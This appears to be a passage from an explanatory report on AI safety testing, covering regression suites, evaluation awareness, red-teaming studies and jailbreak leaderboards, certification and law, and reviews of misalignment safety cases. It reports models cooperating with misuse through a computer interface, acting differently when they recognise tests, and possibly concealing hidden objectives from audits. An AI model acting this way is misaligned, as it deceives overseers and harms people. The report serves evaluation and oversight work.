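Conley and Chang also propose holding a release for review if the failure rate rises by more than 3 points for any of the three most successful attack procedures or any of the three weakest content types. They chose 3 points because the margin of error on a model's full set of single prompts was at most 2.1, but a single procedure has fewer prompts and so a wider margin. With 200 prompts and a 30% failure rate, for example, the margin is about 6 points either way, so this rule could often hold back a version that hasn't become less safe. Comparing the same prompts one by one, as described earlier, would reduce that problem.

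### A different interface

A model that refuses a request in a chat window may carry it out while operating a computer. In a small Anthropic pilot, an auditing model gave Claude Opus 4.6 a test computer with a graphical interface and ordinary office programs. Some kinds of misuse appeared that were absent or much rarer in text-only tests. In one case, Claude wrote detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon in a spreadsheet. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective in this setting.

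Anthropic gives no rates for the pilot, so the size of the gap is unknown. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly, so the gap was not a regression, and comparing the two versions might not have revealed it.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested. That overall result doesn't show whether the gap between text and graphical interfaces has closed.

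The company can look for such a gap by sending the same request through every interface its customers use, such as chat, uploaded files and connected tools. As in the tests with dummy data, the judge needs to see the files and messages the assistant produces as well as its reply.

### Recognising a test

When a model recognises a test, its score is distorted only if it also behaves differently as a result. Researchers have better evidence that models recognise tests than that they change their behaviour because of it.

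Claude Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests but mentioned them less often, according to results in its card from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When shown two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. But it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

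Some of models' apparent ability to recognize tests is only sensitivity to format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, below a human baseline of 0.819. When the researchers separated a prompt's purpose from its format, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had seemed good did no better than guessing.

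Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench with different introductions. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response cut average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them that the situation was real cut it slightly more, to 12.2%. If the models simply behaved better when tested, the second introduction should have raised compliance. Both introductions may instead have made the request seem more serious.

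The effect also varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and others in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1% between settings. Anthropic estimates that test awareness modestly reduced Opus 4.6's cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts.

A model can even comply more often when it suspects a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B on harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its skills than when it described the user as testing its limits. This is a correlation, and the model may be more likely to answer requests that look like skills tests for other reasons. Still, the company can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount for test awareness.

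For regression testing, the main danger is that a model's tendency to recognise tests changes between versions. Feng and colleagues compared three stages in the training of the open model OLMo 3. The model remarked on being tested about as often after the second stage as after the first, but much more often after the third, which was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to Bharadwaj's summary, work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK institute found that newer open models make such remarks more often and that this inflates their measured safety. If version B refuses more prompts than version A, the cause may be a stronger safeguard, a greater tendency to recognise tests, or both.

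The most practical remedy is to make tests resemble real use. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a test environment that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company. When the institute ran real tasks in it, models couldn't reliably tell the results from records of actual use. But they could still recognise the safety tests from the tasks themselves. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. The company could therefore start with anonymised customer conversations and change only the part that tests the rule.

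A developer with access to the weights can also directly suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026) demonstrates this with a model trained to add a harmless kind of label to its code during tests. Altering the model's internal activations made it write code in tests as it would in use. The result is easy to interpret because the label has nothing to do with refusal. In safety tests, the same kind of intervention can accidentally weaken refusals, as described earlier.

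### Changes after the test

A test result can also expire. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove a limit on what any test of inputs and outputs can show about a model's behaviour after its weights change. They consider one step of ordinary training:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta;V)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *V* is the new training data, *L* measures the model's error on that data, and α sets the size of the step. Under mild technical conditions, the theorem establishes two results for any set of forbidden responses and any new data. First, a model that never gives a forbidden response before the step may give one after it. Second, no test based only on inputs and outputs can rule this out, even with unlimited queries.

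A model can pass and still fail in use because different weights can produce identical behaviour but respond differently to training. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights, $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, gives the same output for every input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no input-output test could tell the two versions apart. Both versions are then trained for one step on a single example, in which an input of 1 should give 1.1. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the first version's output for that input rises from 1 to 1.02, while the second's rises to 2.00.

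Large models have many more weights than this, so they have more room for hidden differences. The researchers also prove that the number of forbidden responses a model can hide this way can grow in proportion to its surplus weights.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. In the experiments, one harmless update lowered a standard 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model's rate of safe responses on AdvBench only from 97.5% to 97.3%. After the same update, a version that the researchers had deliberately made fragile fell from 95.4% to 8.5%. The effect also depended on the training data, as an update on school mathematics left the fragile version at 92.3%. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training often produces such models, though they think milder forms may occur naturally.

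The result supports testing again after every update, even when the new data looks harmless. If the company fine-tunes version B on its own support conversations, it should run the suite on the fine-tuned copy before releasing it. A system that keeps adjusting its weights while in use is harder to test, because the weights that passed may have changed by the next conversation. The company would have to freeze the weights between tests or accept that each result applies to an earlier version.

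## What does expert red teaming find that a fixed benchmark misses?

In expert red teaming, skilled people search for failures and choose each prompt after seeing how the system answered the last one. Unlike a fixed benchmark, they can find attacks that nobody has written down yet and attacks that work only after someone has adjusted them to a particular product. But two red teams may get different results from the same system, so red teaming is a poor way to measure a small change between versions.

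### How an expert exercise works

The company and the testers first agree on a threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says it should state which tools, skills and resources an attack needs, how capable the attackers are, and which weaknesses and intentions are in scope. For the customer assistant, the attacker might be a dishonest customer with an ordinary account and no technical training who wants another customer's address.

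The company then decides what access to give the testers. They might attack the whole product or the bare model, with or without seeing the system prompt. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of past exercises, crowd workers had limited time and reached the model only through its API. Subject experts had fewer limits on their time and sometimes got a version without safety guardrails. Two of the exercises reportedly involved six or seven months of red teaming before release.

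The testers build on small weaknesses as they find them. If the assistant refuses to give Anna's address but confirms that she lives in Leeds, the tester can use that detail in the next prompt.

When an attack seems to work, a subject specialist judges whether the answer would help someone do harm, because a person who is good at getting past refusals may not know whether a biology protocol would work. A leaked address doesn't require a specialist, since anyone can check it against the database.

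The testers then report what they found. The security company Gray Swan, in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, advertises reproducible transcripts, severity judgments and raw data on attempts. The developer fixes the problem, and the testers attack the new version. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes how the UK AI Security Institute's red team found attacks, reported them to OpenAI and Anthropic, and worked with both companies on fixes.

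| | Fixed benchmark | Expert red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Measure how often known attacks work | Find failures that nobody has listed |
| Adaptation | None, as every version gets the same prompts | Each prompt depends on earlier answers |
| Knowledge needed | Mostly for writing the prompts and scoring rules | Throughout, to plan attacks and judge answers |
| Repeatability | High, apart from random variation in responses and judging | Low, because teams differ and testers learn |
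| Cost | Low enough to run after every change | Hours to months of skilled work |
| Output | A rate and a list of changed results | Working attacks, with transcripts and severity |

### What an expert's experience adds

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that isolates one part of an expert's contribution, choosing which attack techniques to combine. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

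Timm and colleagues call a combination a universal jailbreak if it passed three rounds in a domain. It had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 different ones, and finally on at least three quarters of the full set of 72. The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random, out of 1,000 | Expert-guided, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
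| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the difference because the expert pool was half the size. Expert guidance led to about 6 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 13 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the rates were 12 and 26 times as high. These rates can't be compared with ordinary attack success rates, which count responses, because a success here is a combination that worked on most requests in a domain.

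The red-teamer didn't tailor the combinations to any model, so the gain came from knowing which techniques tend to work. Someone who could see a model's answers and adjust the prompts would probably find more. The result also depends on one person's experience, and another expert might have chosen better or worse combinations.

Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively but did not uncover new kinds of weakness. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five domains, the two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The study's design partly explains this, because both searches drew on the same 67 techniques. A red-teamer who could invent new techniques might find different weaknesses.

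The correlation is still useful because the company could use easily generated random combinations of known attacks to find its weakest rules, then save the experts' time for those.

FAR.AI also compared two versions of Grok. Ten of the expert-guided attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, a similar number or more were universal on the newer version.

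The biology result is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. When people checked 600 responses to attacks on earlier models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. If that rate applied to every combination, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the qualifying score of 75%. In biology the judges missed 33%, so even a combination that always worked would score about 67% on average and fail to qualify. The judges did record ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, so they must miss a smaller share of successes with some attacks than with others. Still, Grok 4.5 could have weaknesses in biology that the count doesn't show.

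Subject experts reviewed half of the study's 360 requests, but nobody assessed whether the models' answers were accurate or would give an attacker real help.

### When a search finds nothing

Neither search found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%. If those 1,000 were a simple random sample of the 100 million possible combinations, as many as 300,000 could still work. FAR.AI describes its ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

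The tests also excluded methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the model's answers, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues say these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with clean results. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, someone has in fact found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

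Older evidence suggests that the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be very large. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), people who attacked over several messages succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench behaviours. Automated single-message attacks had reported success rates in the single digits against the same defences. The comparison changed both the attacker and the length of the conversation, so it can't show how much of the gap came from human skill. But the scores against automated single-message attacks were a very poor guide to what those defences could withstand.

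In a talk soon after GPT-5's release, Davies reported that the institute's team had broken the safeguards of every frontier model it had tested, though this was taking much more effort as defences improved. If experts eventually break every model, as in Kaur's example of a campaign that works equally well on safe and unsafe systems, the company can learn more from the time or money an attack takes than from whether it succeeds.

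FAR.AI estimates that a random search costs about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 on the other two models, if such a jailbreak exists. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, which assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools and depend heavily on how they are calculated. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI gives $24 in its announcement but estimates $206 in the full report for an attacker who wants one jailbreak and tests it thoroughly before relying on it. A skilled attacker who adapts might spend much less on a well-defended model than a random search would cost.

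### Why two red teams get different results

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says red-teaming results can depend heavily on who takes part, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make, and which tools the model can use. It cites research that questions whether the results are reliable and reproducible. It also warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because flaws often escape notice, particularly when a team has limited access or resources.

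Instructions are the easiest of these factors to study. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some did not define what counted as harmful.

The researchers then used a model as the attacker and changed only its instructions. They adapted five sets of instructions from real exercises into 45 versions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. On one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, compared with about 5% when they named a more specific kind.

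Changing the type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model changed them by a factor of 1.31. Increases of those sizes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. A reader who sees only the success rates could easily mistake a change in the type of harm for a change in the model.

These estimates are imprecise because they rest on three types of harm and five models. The benefit of examples is also uncertain, since the instructions with examples came from different exercises and differed in other ways. Human testers might also respond differently from a model. The study is better evidence that instructions matter than that any particular wording is best. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the text would be risky to release.

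The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, lists what to settle before a red-teaming exercise: the threat, the weakness the team is looking for, the criteria for success, the team's members, their instructions and their access to the model. To compare versions A and B, the company should keep all of these the same.

Testers also learn as they go. If they all attack version A first, they will bring better attacks to version B, which will then look less safe. To allow for this, the company could have half the testers start with each version, without telling them which is newer, and compare how long they take to find the first confirmed leak. With only a few testers, this would still reveal only large differences.

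### Benchmarks made from expert attacks

Some benchmarks try to combine expert attacks with repeatable tests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is one example. Experienced red-teamers attacked several models in March and April 2025, then wrote single prompts that anyone could reuse. A second expert reviewed each prompt. The public set has 500 prompts about weapons, political violence, terrorism and crime.

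Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, which might ask about the history of a crime instead of how to repeat it. Each prompt also has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it contains a particular kind of dangerous detail. Three model judges answer each question by majority vote. The share of "yes" answers is the response's risk score, and a model's overall score is the average over all prompts.

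The separate questions preserve some of the expert's knowledge after the expert has left, because the judges only have to look for specific details. Knight and colleagues report that the panel agreed with people in 89% of cases.

The overall score isn't an attack success rate, though, because a score of 20 could mean either that one response in five was fully harmful or that every response contained a fifth of the details on its list. For a regression test, the company should keep the answers to individual questions, because a new "yes" on the most serious one could matter more than a change in the average.

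To reduce the selection bias described earlier, the team developed about a fifth of the prompts each against models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest against other developers' models. The benchmark doesn't test longer conversations, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teamers lacked the deep subject knowledge of real malicious actors. Some categories are also very small. OpenAI's o3 had a low risk score of 3.57 for illegal weapons, but that category has only nine prompts.

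Scale AI's leaderboard for *Fortress* adds about 510 private prompts to the 500 public ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.1 on the public prompts and 13.0 on the two sets combined, which implies about 11.9 on the private prompts. DeepSeek R1 scored 78 on the public prompts, and its combined score implies about 71 on the private ones. The private prompts therefore seem slightly easier, so a model that had memorised some of the public prompts could score the same on both sets. A change in the gap from one model version to the next would be better evidence of memorisation than the size of the gap.

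Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public competitions, where anyone can try to break models whose names are hidden. In November 2026, 1.4% of single attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra in the chemical weapons benchmark and 2.9% in the biological one. The rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark prompts private, so outsiders can't check them, which matters more than usual because the company sells red teaming and safety training.

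Readers of competition results also need to know what counts as an attempt. In one competition, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. Of those messages, 2.8% broke a model's safeguards, but 26% of the participants succeeded at least once. A company worried about persistent attackers would learn more from the 26% figure, although participants could choose from many models and send far more messages than most real attackers would.

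Competitions can also help a company decide which attacks to collect. The US standards agency NIST analysed a competition with Gray Swan and found that attacks on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Attacks that succeed against robust models therefore make better test prompts than attacks that work only on weak ones.

### Turning a finding into a regression test

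Timm and colleagues recommend turning the jailbreaks red teams discover into reusable templates for later tests. Suppose a tester gets the customer assistant to reveal Anna's address after 14 messages. The company can remove messages one at a time and rerun the rest to find the shortest conversation that still causes the leak. It should also state the failure in a form a program can check, for example that the reply or an outgoing email contains someone else's address.

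Next, the company writes variants with different invented customers, situations and wording. If the original attack asked for dangerous content, the variants can use one of the harmless stand-ins described earlier. The company then runs every variant on the old version. If the old version passes a harmless variant, the substitution may have removed whatever caused the failure, and that variant can't show whether a fix works.

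The old version should fail and the fixed version should pass, but one run of each isn't enough. Suppose the old version leaks the address in 10% of runs. A fix that did nothing would pass 20 runs in a row about 12% of the time. The company would need 29 passing runs in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

The company should hide some of the variants from the developers who write the fix. Suppose it has 30 variants and shows the developers 20. If the fixed version passes all 20 but fails on 4 of the 10 hidden ones, the developers have probably blocked particular wordings and left the weakness in place, much as training on known attacks did in the "purple" experiments. Once the developers have seen the hidden variants, the company needs new ones for the next fix.

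The test should also include Anna's request for her own address, to catch a fix that blocks every question about addresses.

### What a fixed test loses

A scripted test sends the same messages however the system replies. Suppose the patched version answers the first message differently, so that the second no longer makes sense. The test would record a pass because the conversation had changed, even if the weakness was still there. A human tester would notice and change the next message. The company can reduce this problem by reading some of the passing conversations or by letting a model rewrite the later messages, though rewriting them makes the test less repeatable.

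Gray Swan's Andy Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that benchmarks with fixed attacks can give developers a false sense of security. This is a fair warning about good scores, although Gray Swan sells the alternative. It applies less to regression tests that only check whether an old fault has returned, because a failure is informative even if a pass is not.

A fixed test also doesn't show how much effort it took to find the attack. If testers needed two hours to break version A and forty to break version B, the safeguards have probably improved a lot. But once the company has turned both attacks into tests and fixed both faults, it sees only two passes. It should record the hours, the number of attempts and the testers' notes alongside each test.

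The testers may also record what they would have tried next, which gives the next team somewhere to start. The company could run the fixed tests after every change and bring the experts back when it adds a tool, moves to a new model or learns of a new kind of attack. Those are the changes most likely to create failures that the existing tests don't cover.

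## Why is a benchmark pass not a deployment certificate?

A deployment certificate is a formal statement by an accountable body that a defined system meets a stated standard for a stated use. A benchmark pass shows only that a system followed certain rules on certain prompts. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, that also means only that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

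### What certification needs

Suppose a hospital asks the company for a certificate before it lets patients use version B of the assistant. The table shows what certification would require and how much of that the regression suite could supply.

| Requirement | What the suite supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A defined system and use | The model version, settings and prompts behind each result | Who will use the assistant, for what, and with which tools |
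| A stated standard | A pass mark for the rules under test | A reason to think that this mark is safe enough for patients |
| A competent, accountable assessor | Nothing | Someone with the right skills who is independent and answers for the conclusion |
| Evidence beyond test scores | Nothing | Design documents, access controls, expert attacks and incident records |
| A decision | A result that can block a release | A person or body that accepts the remaining risk |
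| Review after changes | A quick retest of known failures | A rule for when a change needs a fresh assessment |

The assessor may be the hardest to find. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, say auditors should have standardised training and accreditation, but such schemes are only beginning to appear for AI. They define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include another department of the same company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

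An assessor also needs to see how the company produced its scores. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tested five safety benchmarks by editing the questions and checking whether the scores changed only when they should. In one version of their program, an edit to the format of the questions never reached the model on two of the benchmarks, so the scores would have looked perfectly stable. In another version, the program could read only 44% of one model's answers on one benchmark and marked the rest wrong. The researchers also introduced a new error while fixing an old one. This was a small study of two models, and the errors were the researchers' own, but nobody could have spotted them from the reported scores alone.

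### Certificates, audits and safety cases

A product certificate covers a particular system and use. If the hospital's certificate is for version B, it doesn't automatically cover version C, or version B with a new tool for booking appointments.

A management system certificate covers how an organisation works. To meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an organisation that develops or uses AI systems must set a policy for managing them, assess risks, choose controls, monitor the results and correct faults. A certified company could still release a version that leaks addresses. The certificate gives customers some reason to expect the company to look for the leak and fix it, but it doesn't show that any particular product is safe.

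An audit is an examination that can end with a list of faults instead of a certificate. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues borrow a distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements and an assurance also examines the processes that produced them. They use "audit" for an examination of an AI system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and "assurance" for one that also covers how people built and managed the system from the start. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. If the company tells the hospital it passed an audit, the hospital should therefore ask what the auditor examined and against which criteria.

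A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, with evidence for each step. The developer usually writes it, and someone else can then judge it. For the address rule, the company might argue that attackers rarely get the model to reveal an address, that the database limits which addresses the model can see, and that staff would notice a leak within an hour. The regression suite provides evidence only for the first of these three claims.

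### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. Their developers must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025. A regression suite can provide some of the testing, but it can't fulfil the other duties.

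The Act's conformity assessment is a separate process for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or help emergency services decide which patients to treat first. The provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider carries out this assessment itself for most uses the Act lists as high-risk. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body, as do medical devices and other products that already require one. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

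The Act originally set these requirements to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check which dates are in force.

Three US state laws cover developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports describing how they assessed catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

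Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much these audits reveal will depend on their criteria, because a developer with a weak framework could pass an audit that checked only whether it had followed that framework.

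None of these laws treats a benchmark score as sufficient. Li, Fan and Zhuang note that Article 55, NIST's voluntary risk framework and China's national standard GB/T 45654 don't require any particular academic benchmark. All three call for documented evidence of what the developer measured, how, and with what uncertainty. Under the state laws, a developer could use a score as part of its evidence, but not in place of a framework, an incident report or an audit.

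Most of these duties fall on the companies that develop the largest models. The company with the customer assistant builds on someone else's model, so it probably has few such duties unless it sells the assistant for a high-risk use.

### A benchmark inside a management system

The industry association MLCommons has designed a jailbreak benchmark to fit into a management system. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5, a draft from October 2025. For text models, it starts with 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm and sends each one to the model unchanged. A program then rewrites every prompt using each attack technique in the set, and the model answers again. The headline measure is

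$$\text{resilience gap}=\text{safe rate on plain prompts}-\text{safe rate under attack}$$

Attacks lowered the average safe rate of 39 models with openly downloadable weights from 79.9% to 60.1%. They also lowered the grade of 35 of the models.

The judge's errors could account for some of that gap. On a small labelled sample of responses to attacks, the judge missed 17.1% of the rule-breaking responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 29.7% of any set of responses, but it flagged only 20.1% of the responses to plain prompts. Unless the sample was unusually hard to judge, the judge must raise false alarms less often on plain prompts than on attacks, which inflates the gap.

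Suppose the judge wrongly flags about 5% of acceptable responses to plain prompts, and the other error rates are the same for both sets. The true rate of rule-breaking would then be about 19% with or without the attacks, and the judge's errors would account for the entire gap. The attacks probably had some effect, but the published error rates don't show how large it was.

A small gap can also mislead. Sexual content had the smallest gap of any category, 6.4 points, because the models already did badly on the plain prompts, and it had the lowest safe rate under attack, 52.9%. A company that set a limit only on the gap would approve its weakest category first, so it should also set a minimum safe rate under attack. MLCommons reports the gap and the safe rates on plain prompts and under attack.

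The grades compare each model with a reference model. A model is "Good" if it breaks the rules between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as the reference model. If the reference model broke the rules on 20% of prompts, a model that broke them on 29% would still be "Good". The grades help a buyer compare products, but a certificate for patients would need a standard based on what patients can safely tolerate.

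Goel and colleagues map the benchmark onto ISO/IEC 42001. Before testing, a company sets the largest gap it will accept for each kind of harm. If the gap is larger, the company reassesses the risk, chooses safeguards and records its reasons, retests, and holds a management review. It repeats the test when the model changes or a new class of attack appears. It keeps the settings, the judge's version, logs of every prompt and response, and the minutes of the management review for auditors. They can use these records to check whether the company acted on a bad result, which the score alone wouldn't show.

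The researchers describe the results as "indicators, not guarantees" and say the grades aren't a risk assessment, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* has a similar warning about FAR.AI's ranking. The MLCommons draft covers only single-turn conversations in English, and MLCommons says the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026 but still listed version 0.5 as its draft release in June.

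### The audit gap

A better judge and more prompts would fix some of these problems. But in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no behavioural test will ever be enough to verify some claims. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test gives the same answers as a model that never had one, so a clean result provides no evidence either way.

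This is correct if the concealment is perfect. If audits instead caught 30% of models with a hidden objective and never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would cut the odds of a hidden objective by 30%. That is some evidence, but far too little to certify a model for deployment. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as how well a model handles a specified kind of input.

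They define the audit gap as the difference between the model access needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the access independent evaluators can get. Their scale of access has five levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. The higher levels are, in order, access to documents, partial access to the model's internal workings, full access to its weights and training data, and inspection by the state.

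They rated 21 instruments, including 17 laws, standards and policies since 2019 and four others for comparison. Sixteen were amber, meaning better access arrangements could at least partly close the gap. Three were red because evaluators can't get the necessary access at scale. Only Singapore's framework was partly green, because ordinary tests can check most of the claims in its AI Verify toolkit. A UN resolution had no rating.

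The ratings depend heavily on judgment. In their table, Seth and Sankarapu list the same access level for Article 55 and SB 53, behavioural tests plus documents, but they rate Article 55 amber and SB 53 red. The red rating is based on claims they think SB 53 implies, including the absence of hidden objectives. The explicit requirements they list for SB 53 are a transparency report and incident reporting.

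They checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts, and they acknowledge that many of the instruments deliberately regulate a developer's process instead of requiring proof of an outcome. So their paper gives stronger evidence that tests can't support the most ambitious safety claims than it does that laws require developers to prove them.

One proposal is to add three kinds of evidence from inside the model. The first comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations. The second comes from activation patching, which replaces some activations to find out which parts of the model cause a behaviour. The third comes from comparing the model before and after safety training. In one experiment the proposal cites, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers knew which responses were deceptive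 and had access that independent evaluators rarely get.

An outside evaluator would repeat each analysis in a secure computing environment and publish the result even if the analysis failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler analyses are already practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest models. They give the example of testing whether a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Confirming that it does would be useful, but wouldn't show that the model has no hidden objective. They say governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support if internal evidence turns out to be unreliable.

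### Limited tests in other fields

Certificates in other fields also rest on limited tests. Regulators certify aircraft without flying them through every possible storm. US rules generally require the structure of a large passenger aircraft to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. The manufacturer supports the physical tests with stress calculations and data on materials. Airlines then inspect the aircraft and report defects for as long as it flies.

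Seth and Sankarapu reply that this works partly because engineers understand how aircraft fail, and because physics limits the conditions the aircraft will meet. Frontier AI doesn't yet have comparable limits. Passing 500 prompts doesn't show how much harder an attack would have to be to succeed, so the test has no equivalent of the factor of 1.5. The hours experts need to break a system are perhaps the closest substitute.

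Their reply is convincing for a powerful model with many tools and broad permissions. It is less convincing for a narrow product, because its designers can limit what a failure can do. The company could configure its database to return only the logged-in customer's records. An attacker who gained complete control of the model through Ben's account still couldn't retrieve Anna's address from the database, whatever objectives the model had. A cap on lookups would limit the damage if the permissions were wrong, and monitoring could reveal the mistake.

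With those protections in place, the 500 prompts check that the permissions work in the finished product and are no longer the main evidence for the address rule. An assessor could reasonably certify the rule after inspecting the permissions and the test results. It would be much harder to certify that the assistant never gives a patient dangerous advice. Database permissions can't stop a model from writing a wrong dose, so that claim would depend much more on the model's behaviour, checks by staff and limits on the questions it may answer.

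### METR's review of a safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains something close to a safety case for its most capable models. In a section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

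To support the claim about unnoticed misalignment, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. A regression suite would be part of the alignment assessment, so it would provide only some of the evidence for a single claim.

The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

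They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

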